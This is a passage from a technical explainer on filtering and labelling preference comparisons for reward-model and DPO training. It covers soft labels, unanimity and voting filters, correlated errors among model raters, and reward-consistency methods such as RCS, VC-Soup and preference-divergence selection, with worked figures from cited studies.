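For a 2–1 vote, p is 2/3, and the soft-label loss is lowest when Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.69. If the two scores start out equal, the weighted label and the soft label at first widen the gap between them at the same rate. The soft label stops widening it at 0.69, where the reward model predicts a 67% chance that a rater will pick A, but the weighted label continues past that point, so the model may come to treat a narrow win as certain. An evenly split vote gets a weight of zero, which amounts to dropping the pair, whereas a soft label of 0.5 trains the model to score both responses equally.

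Soft labels don't require a new loss function. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has, on average, the same objective as training on soft labels.

The table shows how each rule applies to four pairs, each judged by three raters. The threshold rule requires a majority of raters to agree on helpfulness and all three to agree on harmlessness. Weights and soft labels are listed with helpfulness first, then harmlessness.

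| Pair | More helpful | More harmless | Unanimity | Threshold | More ratings? | Weights | Soft labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 3–0 | A, 3–0 | Keep | Keep | No | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | A, 3–0 | B, 3–0 | Keep | Keep | No | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | A, 2–1 | A, 3–0 | Drop | Keep | Yes, on helpfulness | 0.33, 1 | 0.67, 1 |
| 4 | A, 2–1 | B, 2–1 | Drop | Drop | Yes, on both | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |

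Pair 2, like the serial-killer pair, passes every test of rater agreement and gets full weight, but it has no single winner. A developer who trains one reward model per criterion can still use it, since each model gets a clear label. A developer who needs one label per pair has to combine the criteria, using safe-first or another rule. Averaging the soft labels would give 0.5 for both pair 2 and pair 4, the same as for two responses that raters couldn't tell apart.

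### When more ratings help

If each rater gives the majority view (the one most possible raters hold) 80% of the time, a 2–1 vote matches that view 80% of the time, and two more ratings raise this to 90%. Estimating the fraction of raters who prefer one response to the other takes far more ratings. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating this fraction to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 ratings per pair when the true fraction is between 30% and 70%, depending on the fraction and the confidence required.

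A cheaper proposed substitute is to train a first reward model and keep the pairs whose two scores differ most. In a test of this method, GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest score differences, more than half got the same answer all 12 times, compared with fewer than 40% among the 20% with the smallest. The score difference therefore predicts agreement only weakly. The test also measured GPT-4's consistency with itself rather than agreement among different raters.

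More ratings can resolve disagreement caused by carelessness, but not disagreement caused by different standards. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They attributed 37% of low-agreement samples to raters applying different thresholds, 29% to raters caring about different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. Asking about each criterion separately might resolve some of the 29%. For the rest, extra ratings would mostly give a more precise measure of how divided people are. Soft labels can use that information, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that they have improved predictions in several settings.

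Some methods weight the raters as well as the pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 raters while it trains the model. Llama-3-8B scored 41.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, when trained this way, compared with 36.7 under ordinary DPO. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) makes larger updates on pairs where raters with high estimated reliability agree. Both methods infer reliability from the ratings themselves, so, like Scale AI's removal of raters, they may penalise unusual tastes.

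### What unanimity costs

If three raters each independently give the majority view 80% of the time, their vote is unanimous with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. The table shows how many pairs remain when a developer requires unanimous votes on several criteria, assuming that votes on different criteria are also independent.

| How often each rater gives the majority view | One criterion | Two criteria | Five criteria |
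|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 52% | 27% | 4% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 21% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 46% |

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree gives the developer cleaner labels. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of preferring the more popular response, a majority of three favours the less popular one on 10.4% of pairs, but only 1.5% of unanimous votes do. Requiring unanimity from a larger panel discards even more data, since five raters would be unanimous on only 33% of pairs.

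Requiring unanimity on both criteria removes fewer pairs if some pairs are easy on every criterion. Suppose three raters always agree on half the pairs, and each gives the majority view 60% of the time on the other half. Each rater still gives the majority view 80% of the time on average, but raters are unanimous on one criterion for 64% of pairs and on both for 54%.

Raters can also agree unanimously by chance. If three raters label each pair, half the pairs are toss-ups, and each rater gives the majority view 95% of the time on the rest, about 23% of the unanimous pairs will be toss-ups.

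### A unanimity filter checked against people

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* compares its model raters' votes with human judgments. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each compared two corrections of the same sentence and could not call a tie. They chose a winner overall, then on grammaticality, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. The paper requires unanimity only on the overall choice and uses majority votes for the three criteria.

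Votes were unanimous on 4,846 of 8,093 pairs (59.9%), and the researchers drew 2,400 of those unanimous pairs at random for training. Four people then judged 50 pairs with unanimous votes and 50 with split votes. They could pick either correction or answer "difficult", and a pair had a human consensus if at least three of the four picked the same correction.

| | Kept (3–0) | Discarded (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
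| Pairs with a human consensus | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Agreement between two people | 49.7% | 41.7% |
| Models matched the human consensus | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

People reached a consensus more often on the kept pairs, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.027). The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, because it is based on only 50 pairs in total.

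Many of the kept pairs were still unclear to people. On 26 of the 50, people either reached no consensus or reached one that contradicted the models. Four people choosing between the two corrections at random would reach a consensus on 62.5% of pairs, and any two of them would agree half the time. The option to answer "difficult" lowers those chance rates by an amount that depends on how often people used it.

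On individual criteria, the models matched the human consensus on 12 of 13 kept pairs for grammaticality (92.3%), 21 of 25 for faithfulness (84.0%) and 22 of 29 for fluency (75.9%). Grammaticality has the highest agreement, but people reached a consensus on it for only 13 of the 50 pairs, possibly because both corrections were usually grammatical.

The researchers also compared the models with SEEDA, an existing set of human judgments of grammar corrections. On the overall choice, the majority vote matched the human judgments 79.0% of the time, and unanimous votes matched 83.1%. For faithfulness, the figures were 49.0% and 56.1%. SEEDA's judgments don't appear to rate faithfulness separately, so the low figures may only mean that people often preferred the less faithful correction overall. Individually, the three models ranged from 39.5% to 68.5% on faithfulness, so the majority vote did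 worse than the best single model.

The filter also left many conflicting pairs in the training data. The losing correction was better on faithfulness in 1,136 of the 2,400 pairs, on fluency in 221 and on grammaticality in 33. At least 46% of the pairs are therefore conflicting by majority vote, even though all three models agreed on every overall winner.

### Training on the pairs that raters agree on

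Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, compared chatbots trained with and without such a filter, which the grammar study didn't do. They had GPT-4o write two responses to each of about 10,000 open-ended prompts, with both meant to be good and to differ only slightly. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, gave each response an overall score and agreed on the winner in 63% of pairs. Yin and Shi report 80–90% agreement for older datasets with larger gaps in quality.

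Yin and Shi trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on different selections of these pairs, which they call Donkey. They then tested the model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark.

| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.69 | 47.5 | 42.60 |
| All pairs, random labels | 10,000 | 43.01 | 49.7 | 46.36 |
| All pairs, Skywork-Reward's labels | 10,000 | 48.20 | 64.6 | 56.40 |
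| All pairs, ArmoRM's labels | 10,000 | 49.29 | 60.0 | 54.65 |
| Pairs on which both agreed | 6,000 | 52.21 | 59.5 | 55.86 |
| Subset with Skywork-Reward's labels | 6,000 | 47.15 | 57.1 | 52.13 |
| Subset with ArmoRM's labels | 6,000 | 49.80 | 54.1 | 51.95 |
| Agreed pairs, plus random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 51.23 | 58.0 | 54.62 |

With about 6,000 pairs, training on those the two reward models agreed on raised the average score by almost 4 points over training on either model's labels alone. But training on all the data with Skywork-Reward's labels did slightly better. Filtering reduced the amount of training data but not the rating effort, because both reward models had to score every pair first.

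The experiment also suggests how useful the disputed pairs were. Random labels on those pairs gave an average score of 54.62, almost the same as ArmoRM's own labels (54.65), while Skywork-Reward's gave 56.40. Skywork-Reward's preferences on these pairs therefore seem to have helped, unlike ArmoRM's. However, Yin and Shi give no margins of error, and the results differ by benchmark. The model trained on all of Skywork-Reward's labels beats the model trained on agreed pairs on Arena-Hard but loses to it on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length. Its answers were about 15% longer, which may explain part of the difference.

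When Yin and Shi required agreement from a third and then a fourth judge, the data shrank from 6,300 pairs to 4,000 and 3,000, and the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 52.21 to 50.79 and 46.70. They attribute the decline to the loss of data. Consistent with this, the score with Skywork-Reward's labels alone was 47.15 for 6,000 pairs and 39.88 for 2,000. Training on the 3,000 pairs that all four judges agreed on therefore gave about the same score as training on 6,000 pairs labelled by Skywork-Reward alone.

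### Removing pairs that several models reject

A developer can also use agreement among models to check existing labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. In the voting methods, six public reward models checked each pair, and a model voted against the label if it scored the rejected response higher. One rule removed or relabeled a pair when at least four models voted against its label. The other required all six to do so, which made it more lenient toward existing labels.

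For each rule, Yeh and Li tried both removing the pair and flipping its label. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the resulting data and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score on each dataset.

| Treatment | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
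| Remove if most object | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Flip if most object | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Remove if all six object | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Flip if all six object | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Flipping the labels of those pairs instead did worse, perhaps because reversing a label doesn't help when neither response is much use. Yeh and Li read 50 rejected pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had prompts too poor to get a useful response, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data.

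It is harder to explain why removing only the pairs that all six models reject cut the score on PKU-SafeRLHF by almost half, since a majority vote would reject those pairs too. Yeh and Li suggest that voting beats a single judge because pairs with two harmful responses get mixed votes and are more likely to be removed. But if the models voted at random on such a pair, at least four of the six would reject it only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge.

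The advantage of majority removal was also less consistent on other measures. When GPT-4o compared responses from models trained on cleaned and original data, majority removal was the best method only on HelpSteer2. Across five base models and four datasets, it raised the average score in 15 of 20 cases. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many good pairs a method removes without known correct labels. The reward model that scored the results may also score responses similarly to the six reward models that selected the data.

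### When model raters share their mistakes

The retention figures above assume that raters err independently, but model raters can share a bias. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight leading language models where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. Raters compared pairs of responses that differed mainly in the advertisement's position, and answered six questions about each pair, including which response they preferred overall. The researchers converted these choices into a score for each of the four positions, with the scores adding up to 1.

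People preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer (0.352) to one after the answer (0.281). When a label marked it as sponsored, they preferred it after the answer (0.364 against 0.252). All eight models also favoured placement after the answer for labelled advertisements, but seven of them, unlike people, favoured it for unlabelled ones too. Claude Opus 4.6 gave this placement 0.688 without a label, more than twice the human score.

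Agreement between the models didn't reveal this shared lean. Their average kappa was only about 0.4, so a developer might have assumed that they were judging independently. But a majority vote of all eight predicted human answers less accurately than a much smaller model trained on such answers. The models also answered an average of 31% of questions inconsistently when Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the responses. If several models favour whichever response comes first, they can agree for that reason alone, so a developer should vary the order separately for each model.

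A standard formula converts the average correlation between raters' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were as informative as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models are equivalent to 3.51 independent raters, even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

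Shared errors make a unanimity filter look better than it is. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, but they always give the same answer on 39% of pairs, right or wrong, and judge the rest independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39. The filter keeps 71% of pairs, compared with 52% if the raters were fully independent, but about 12% of the labels it keeps are wrong, compared with 1.5%. That error rate is slightly worse than that of a majority vote of three independent raters, which would keep every pair. Unless people had also rated a sample of the pairs, the developer would notice only that more had passed.

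## How are comparisons chosen when the criteria themselves disagree?

Filters on rater votes can leave conflicting pairs, such as the serial-killer pair, in the data. A developer can keep only pairs in which the criteria favour the same response, instead of ranking the criteria to pick a winner, as safe-first does. Most methods that do this rely on *reward gaps*. The reward gap on a criterion is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score.

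### A winner on every criterion

The simplest of these filters comes from Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*. A pair passes if the preferred response has the higher score on every criterion:

r_j(x, y_w) > r_j(x, y_l) for every criterion j

Here r_j is the reward model for criterion j. Xu and colleagues call this property *reward consistency*. A pair that ties on any criterion fails the test, but *STAGE* describes a version that allows ties.

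About 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2 fail the test on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reported 40%, but counted only pairs in which the winner failed to beat the loser on harmlessness. Both figures could be right if the helpfulness reward model's scores contradicted the dataset's own label in another 20% of pairs. A third of the failures would then be disagreements about helpfulness between a reward model and the human raters, rather than conflicts between criteria.

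### What the gradient lemma proves

Xu and colleagues support the test with a lemma about gradients, which determine the direction and size of each change that training makes to a model. Let G₁ be the gradient for criterion 1 alone, G₁₊₂ the gradient when training includes both criteria, and ΔG₂ = G₁₊₂ − G₁. According to the lemma, G₁ · ΔG₂ ≥ 0 if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. A negative product means that adding criterion 2 works against criterion 1.

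The proof starts from the loss in MODPO and SPO, two methods that extend DPO to several criteria. For a pair with a label on criterion 1, the loss is −log σ(z), where

z = (β/w₁) [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))] − (w₂/w₁) Δr₂

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability, β is a constant, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the criteria, and Δr₂ is the reward gap on criterion 2. The first term is DPO's usual score difference, and the second is the addition. Differentiating the loss gives

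gradient = −(β/w₁) σ(−z) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

The part in brackets sets the direction of the step, toward the preferred response and away from the other. Δr₂ comes from a fixed reward model, so it doesn't appear there and affects only σ(−z), which sets the size of the step. If Δr₂ is positive, z falls and the step gets longer, so ΔG₂ points the same way as G₁. If Δr₂ is negative, the step gets shorter and ΔG₂ points the opposite way. Leaving aside exact ties, this proves the lemma for two criteria, because the preferred response wins on criterion 1 and the pair is therefore consistent exactly when Δr₂ is positive.

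At the start of training, the first term of z is 0. With equal weights, σ(−z) is then 0.50 without criterion 2. If the criteria agree on a pair and Δr₂ is 1, σ(−z) rises to 0.73 and the step is 46% longer. If they conflict and Δr₂ is −1, it falls to 0.27 and the step is 46% shorter, but the model still moves toward the response that criterion 2 rejects.

The lemma doesn't cover plain DPO, which Xu and colleagues use in most of their experiments. DPO's loss has no Δr₂ term, so ΔG₂ is zero for every pair. An argument in *VC-Soup* fits DPO better. If the helpfulness label favours response A and the harmlessness label favours response B, DPO training on one label pushes the model in the opposite direction from training on the other, and removing the pair removes this conflict. Neither argument guarantees improvement on every criterion, because a step that helps on one pair can make responses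 to other prompts worse. Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim this guarantee in their abstract.

The "only if" part of the lemma also fails with three criteria. The addition to z becomes −(w₂Δr₂ + w₃Δr₃)/w₁, so the step gets longer whenever the weighted sum of the gaps is positive. With equal weights, a gap of 2 on criterion 2 and −1 on criterion 3 lengthens the step, even though criterion 3 favours the other response. The formula therefore supports filtering on that sum, although Xu and colleagues write that the step lengthens only for reward-consistent pairs.

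### Training on consistent and inconsistent pairs

To test the idea, Xu and colleagues first used DPO to make a version of Llama 3 more harmless. They then trained it for helpfulness on all the pairs in another dataset, only the consistent pairs, or only the inconsistent ones. The harmless rate in the table is the share of replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that a safety classifier judged harmless. The helpful win rate is how often GPT-4o, instructed to ignore harm, preferred the trained model's AlpacaEval answers to those of the model before any preference training.

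| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All original pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The paper's main text names UltraFeedback as the helpfulness dataset, but an appendix names HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback is probably correct, because the figures for all original pairs exactly match the paper's later UltraFeedback results.

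Consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain (7 percentage points compared with 36). Xu and colleagues suggest that having less data may explain the smaller gain. But the inconsistent pairs were also only part of the data, and they raised helpfulness slightly more than the full set did.

The harmlessness score may be another reason. It came from the harmless model and measured how much that model's safety training had raised the probability of each response. A model trained on safety data may favour cautious replies in general. If so, a fuller or more direct answer to an ordinary question could fail the test without being more harmful.

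### Sampling new responses until a pair passes

*Reward Consistency Sampling* (RCS) avoids some of this loss by making new pairs. For each prompt, a model adds eight responses to the original two, giving 45 possible pairs. Reward models score every response on every criterion, and RCS discards the inconsistent pairs. From the rest, it picks the pair with the largest score gap on the current criterion if the developer is training on one criterion after another, or the largest weighted average gap if the developer is training on all of them at once.

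Xu and colleagues give an example with three replies to a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry. The first scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, the second 0.5 and 0.8, and the third 0.4 and 1.0. Only the first and second form a consistent pair, because the first scores higher on both criteria. The third reply just says that marrying a sibling is not advisable, so it is the most harmless and the least helpful, and the two criteria disagree when it is compared with either of the others.

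Sampling more responses makes a consistent pair much easier to find. If two criteria were unrelated and never tied, a set of n responses would lack a consistent pair only when one criterion ranked them in exactly the reverse order of the other. The chance of that is 1/n!, which is 50% for two responses, 17% for three and about one in 3.6 million for ten. But when helping causes the harm, as in the serial-killer request, the two rankings may be close to reversed, and sampling more responses will then make less difference.

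The next table compares RCS with other ways of preparing the data for the same harmless model, all using DPO. Each cell gives the harmless rate, then the helpful win rate.

| Data for helpfulness training | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.53%, 72.29% | 71.24%, 60.24% |
| Original pairs mixed with harmlessness pairs | 76.53%, 63.72% | 83.26%, 52.09% |
| New responses, best and worst by average score | 74.57%, 66.88% | 80.76%, 55.40% |
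| RCS | 84.42%, 71.13% | 84.15%, 62.85% |

On UltraFeedback, the harmless rate started at 90.38% and fell by 6 points with RCS, compared with 34 points with the original pairs. The helpful win rate was only about 1 point lower with RCS than with the original pairs.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of RCS one at a time on HelpSteer2. Without the consistency test, the model reached 70.00% on harmlessness and 69.56% on helpfulness, so the test raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. RCS still beat the original pairs on helpfulness because of the new responses. When the researchers kept the test but picked a consistent pair at random instead of the one with the largest gap, the model reached 86.73% on harmlessness and 55.04% on helpfulness.

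The trade-off disappeared when they trained on both criteria at once. The original data gave 56.15% on harmlessness and 71.05% on helpfulness. Choosing new pairs by average score alone gave 94.03% and 70.06%, and adding the consistency test, as RCS does, raised these to 96.34% and 77.01%. The paper's headline improvement of 23.07% is RCS's average gain over the original data on the two measures, in percentage points, so most of it comes from harmlessness.

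### Relaxing the test

A developer can add some inconsistent pairs back to the data. Xu and colleagues added original pairs that were only slightly inconsistent, with a reward gap between −1 and 0. When these pairs made up 10% of the data, the harmless rate fell from 84.42% to 82.11%, and the helpful win rate rose from 71.13% to 73.04%. At 20%, the harmless rate fell to 75.00%, while the helpful win rate rose only to 74.28%.

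Another option is to leave a criterion out of the test. In an experiment that trained a model for truthfulness after harmlessness and helpfulness, RCS with all three criteria gave a harmless rate of 62.11% and a helpful win rate of 76.14%. Leaving helpfulness out of the test changed these to 72.30% and 72.90%, while leaving out harmlessness changed them to 55.19% and 77.90%. Truthfulness stayed at about 68% in all three cases. Choosing which criteria to test therefore works much like choosing weights, since it moves the model toward the criteria that remain.

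A response passes this test even if it wins only narrowly on every criterion, so the test can be made stricter by requiring a minimum gap. With a smaller model, requiring a gap of more than 0.2 raised the harmless rate from 80.76% to 82.11% and the helpful win rate from 61.98% to 62.36%. Both changes are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

### Measuring consistency as an angle

*VC-Soup* replaces the pass-or-fail test with a score. It treats the reward gaps on n criteria as a vector, (g₁, …, g_n), and takes the cosine of the angle between this vector and (1, …, 1):

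score = (g₁ + … + g_n) / (√n × √(g₁² + … + g_n²))

The score is 1 if the preferred response wins by the same amount on every criterion, 0 if the gaps cancel out, and −1 if it loses by the same amount on every criterion. Gaps of (2, 1) give 0.95, and gaps of (2, −1) give 0.32. But gaps of (0.1, 0.1) give 1.00, so a near-tie scores higher than a clear win on both criteria with gaps of (2, 1).

*VC-Soup* scales each criterion's rewards before calculating the cosine, by subtracting the dataset's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. The average cancels out when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so scaling only divides each criterion's gaps by a constant that is the same for every pair. This stops a criterion with a wide range of scores from dominating the others, but near-ties can still get the highest cosine. A response that wins by 0.1 standard deviations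 on both criteria gets 1.00, while one that wins by 3 standard deviations on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness gets 0.81. A minimum gap, like the 0.2 that Xu and colleagues tried, would remove the near-ties.

With two criteria, a cut-off of 0.71 (the cosine of 45°) is essentially the same as the reward consistency test, because it keeps pairs only if neither gap is negative. A cut-off of 0 keeps pairs whose gaps add up to more than zero. A cut-off of −0.71 removes only pairs in which both criteria favour the rejected response.

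These cut-offs mean something different with three criteria. Gaps of (1, 1, −0.2) give 0.73, so the pair would pass at 0.71 even though one criterion favours the other response. Excluding all such pairs requires a cut-off of 0.82, but this also excludes pairs such as (1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives only 0.69 because the preferred response wins on every criterion, but by very different amounts.

After filtering, *VC-Soup* trains one copy of Llama 2 per criterion with DPO, then merges the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters. A developer can change the averaging weights without retraining. The table shows average reward-model scores on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

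| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| All helpfulness pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| All harmlessness pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Both of these models, merged | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Filtered helpfulness pairs (cut-off 0.7) | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Filtered harmlessness pairs (cut-off 0.7) | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| Both filtered models, merged | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Filtering the helpfulness pairs lowered helpfulness by 0.28 and raised harmlessness by 2.67. Helpfulness fell much less than when Xu and colleagues trained on consistent pairs alone. One possible reason is that reward models scored both the data and the results, and a model trained on pairs that reward models favour will tend to score well with similar ones. GPT-4 also preferred *VC-Soup*'s responses to those of every rival method on both criteria, but that comparison tested the whole method, not just the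 filter.

When honesty was added as a third criterion, *VC-Soup* had the highest scores on helpfulness (2.617) and honesty (4.439). Its harmlessness score was 0.106, below the 0.455 from a method that combined the three DPO losses. Stricter cut-offs generally improved the merged models but narrowed the range of trade-offs a developer could reach by changing the weights.

The paper explains the benefit of filtering by showing that the filtered copies' parameters lie closer together, which limits the damage from merging them. Training on fewer pairs could also keep the copies close, because each would move less from its starting point. But the changes to their parameters also pointed in more similar directions, which is harder to explain by the amount of data.

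### Adding up the gaps

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, consider datasets in which each pair has a label on only one criterion. They train a small reward model for each criterion and use these models to estimate the missing gaps. For a pair with a label on criterion k, they define *preference divergence* (PD) as

PD = −Σ_(k′≠k) Δr_k′

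A negative PD means that, on balance, the other criteria support the label. The method scales the gaps and caps each one at −1 and 1 before adding them, so that no criterion can dominate. With four criteria, PD therefore runs from −3 to 3. The method then keeps the pairs with the lowest PD and trains on them with ordinary DPO.

With equal weights, PD equals what the other criteria add to z in MODPO's loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the size of the gaps, choosing the lowest PD minimises both an upper and a lower bound on this kind of loss over the full dataset, though not necessarily the loss itself.

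Since PD is a sum, a large gap in one direction on one criterion can outweigh a smaller gap in the opposite direction on another. The table shows the three rules applied to invented pairs labeled for helpfulness, assuming the gaps are already scaled.

| Gaps on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness | Wins on every criterion? | Cosine score | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0.94 | −1.0 |
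| 1, −0.2, 1 | No | 0.73 | −0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | 1.00 | −0.2 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | 0.69 | −0.2 |

The second pair is the only one in which the preferred response is more harmful, but PD ranks it ahead of the last two. PD does avoid the cosine's problem with near-ties, since it gives the third pair a weak score.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept 30% of the pairs from a version of UltraFeedback with four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They also varied how often each criterion supplied the label, to create datasets with different levels of conflict. A conflict here is a label on one criterion that contradicts the overall preference. They attribute such conflicts mainly to poor data, not to real trade-offs. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at the lowest and highest levels of conflict.

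| Training data | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.14 | 16.44 |
| All pairs, with PD added to the loss | 24.73 | 20.99 |
| Random 30% | 19.56 | 18.82 |
| 30% chosen with one reward model for all criteria | 23.34 | 21.76 |
| 30% with the lowest PD | 26.11 | 24.71 |
| 30% with the lowest PD, from the dataset's own ratings | 25.38 | 24.96 |

Increasing conflict lowered the win rate by 4.7 points when training on all pairs but by only 1.4 points with PD selection. At 30% conflict, however, a random subset also did better than all the data, so part of PD selection's advantage over full training may come from using less bad data. PD selection beat a random subset of the same size by 6.6 points at 10% conflict and 5.9 points at 30%. If it worked mainly by removing conflicts, this lead should have grown as conflicts became more common, so PD selection may also help by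 choosing pairs with large, clear differences.

Training on the pairs with the *highest* PD, whose labels conflict most with the other criteria, made the model worse. The same happened in a test on scripts for Taobao Live, a Chinese live-shopping service. The model trained on the highest-PD pairs scored 0.48, where 1 means equal to the starting model, while the one trained on the lowest-PD pairs scored 1.43. So PD identifies harmful labels, although removing them doesn't explain all of the improvement.

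### Filters with a priority order or a vote

Some methods test for consistency and then still rank the criteria. In *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each one on harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes a refined answer. A filter keeps the prompt's responses only if the refined answer scores higher than every earlier one on both criteria. No refined answer can pass if an earlier response already has the highest possible harmlessness score.

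A second check measures how much the scores vary across the earlier responses, using the determinant of their covariance matrix, which is Var(a) × Var(b) − Cov(a, b)² for criteria a and b. The filter drops prompts where the determinant is zero, which happens if either score never changes or if the two scores are perfectly correlated. It also drops prompts where the determinant is too high, because a comparison with GPT-4o suggested that a weaker model's scores are less reliable on those prompts.

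Huang and colleagues then form pairs from the remaining responses. The more harmless response wins, and helpfulness matters only if the two are tied on harmlessness. This is stricter than safe-first, which uses helpfulness to choose whenever both responses are harmless. The data can still contain conflicting pairs, because the filter compares only the refined answer with the others. For example, a response with 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness would beat one with 8 for each.

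On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the filter, the scores were 9.77 and 6.99. Most of the improvement in helpfulness therefore came from the rest of the method.

*Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* selects comparison pairs by vote. Separate models, called verifiers, check each pair for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness. A pair enters the training data if at least k of n verifiers approve it. The paper argues that this can reduce corrupted data exponentially, but that fewer pairs are kept. For example, if four verifiers each independently approve bad pairs 20% of the time and good pairs 90% of the time, requiring all four approvals admits 0.2% of bad pairs and 66% of good ones. Requiring at least three admits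 2.7% of bad pairs and 95% of good ones.

This calculation assumes that every verifier can detect every fault. If each checks a different quality, a pair with a safety problem but no factual errors might fail only the safety check. A three-of-four rule would then admit the pair, even though the three verifiers that approved it had not checked its safety. Approval by three of four verifiers that all check safety would be much better evidence that the pair is safe.

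### One reward model for each criterion

None of these filters measures how much raters agree on a criterion. *VC-Soup* and Zhang and colleagues use one reward model per criterion, and *SPA* uses one model to score both criteria. Xu and colleagues use either one reward model per criterion or a single model, ArmoRM, for all the scores. If people would split 3–2 over which response is more harmless, the reward model still gives one response a higher score, and the filter uses that ranking without accounting for the disagreement.

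Errors by these reward models can make conflicting pairs look consistent. Suppose the criteria conflict in half of all pairs, and each of two reward models picks the right response 80% of the time, independently of the other. A conflicting pair looks consistent when exactly one model is wrong, which happens 32% of the time. A truly consistent pair looks consistent 68% of the time. About 32% of the pairs that pass the filter would therefore be conflicting. If each model were 90% accurate, the share would be 18%.

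RCS may do better than this because it picks pairs with large gaps, on which reward models are usually more reliable. But when it trains on one criterion after another, it selects for a large gap only on the current criterion, and the gap on an earlier one can be barely above zero. Choosing the largest of many estimated gaps also favours pairs whose gap the reward model has overestimated. If all the scores come from one model, a halo effect could make the criteria seem to agree.

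Xu and colleagues tested RCS on HelpSteer2 with four sources of reward scores. Harmless rates ranged from 83.07% to 86.65% and helpful win rates from 61.61% to 63.47%, all higher than with the original data. They argue that errors in the scores matter little because the test depends only on which response scores higher. That holds when the scores are far apart, but when they are close, a small error can change which response scores higher. The similar results also don't show that the reward models selected the same pairs.

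A developer could check this by scoring each criterion with several reward models and recording how often they score the same response higher. The filter could then require agreement among the models on each criterion as well as agreement across criteria. Reward models can make the same mistakes, so several raters would still need to judge a sample of the selected pairs on each criterion.

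## What is lost when disputed or conflicting comparisons are dropped?

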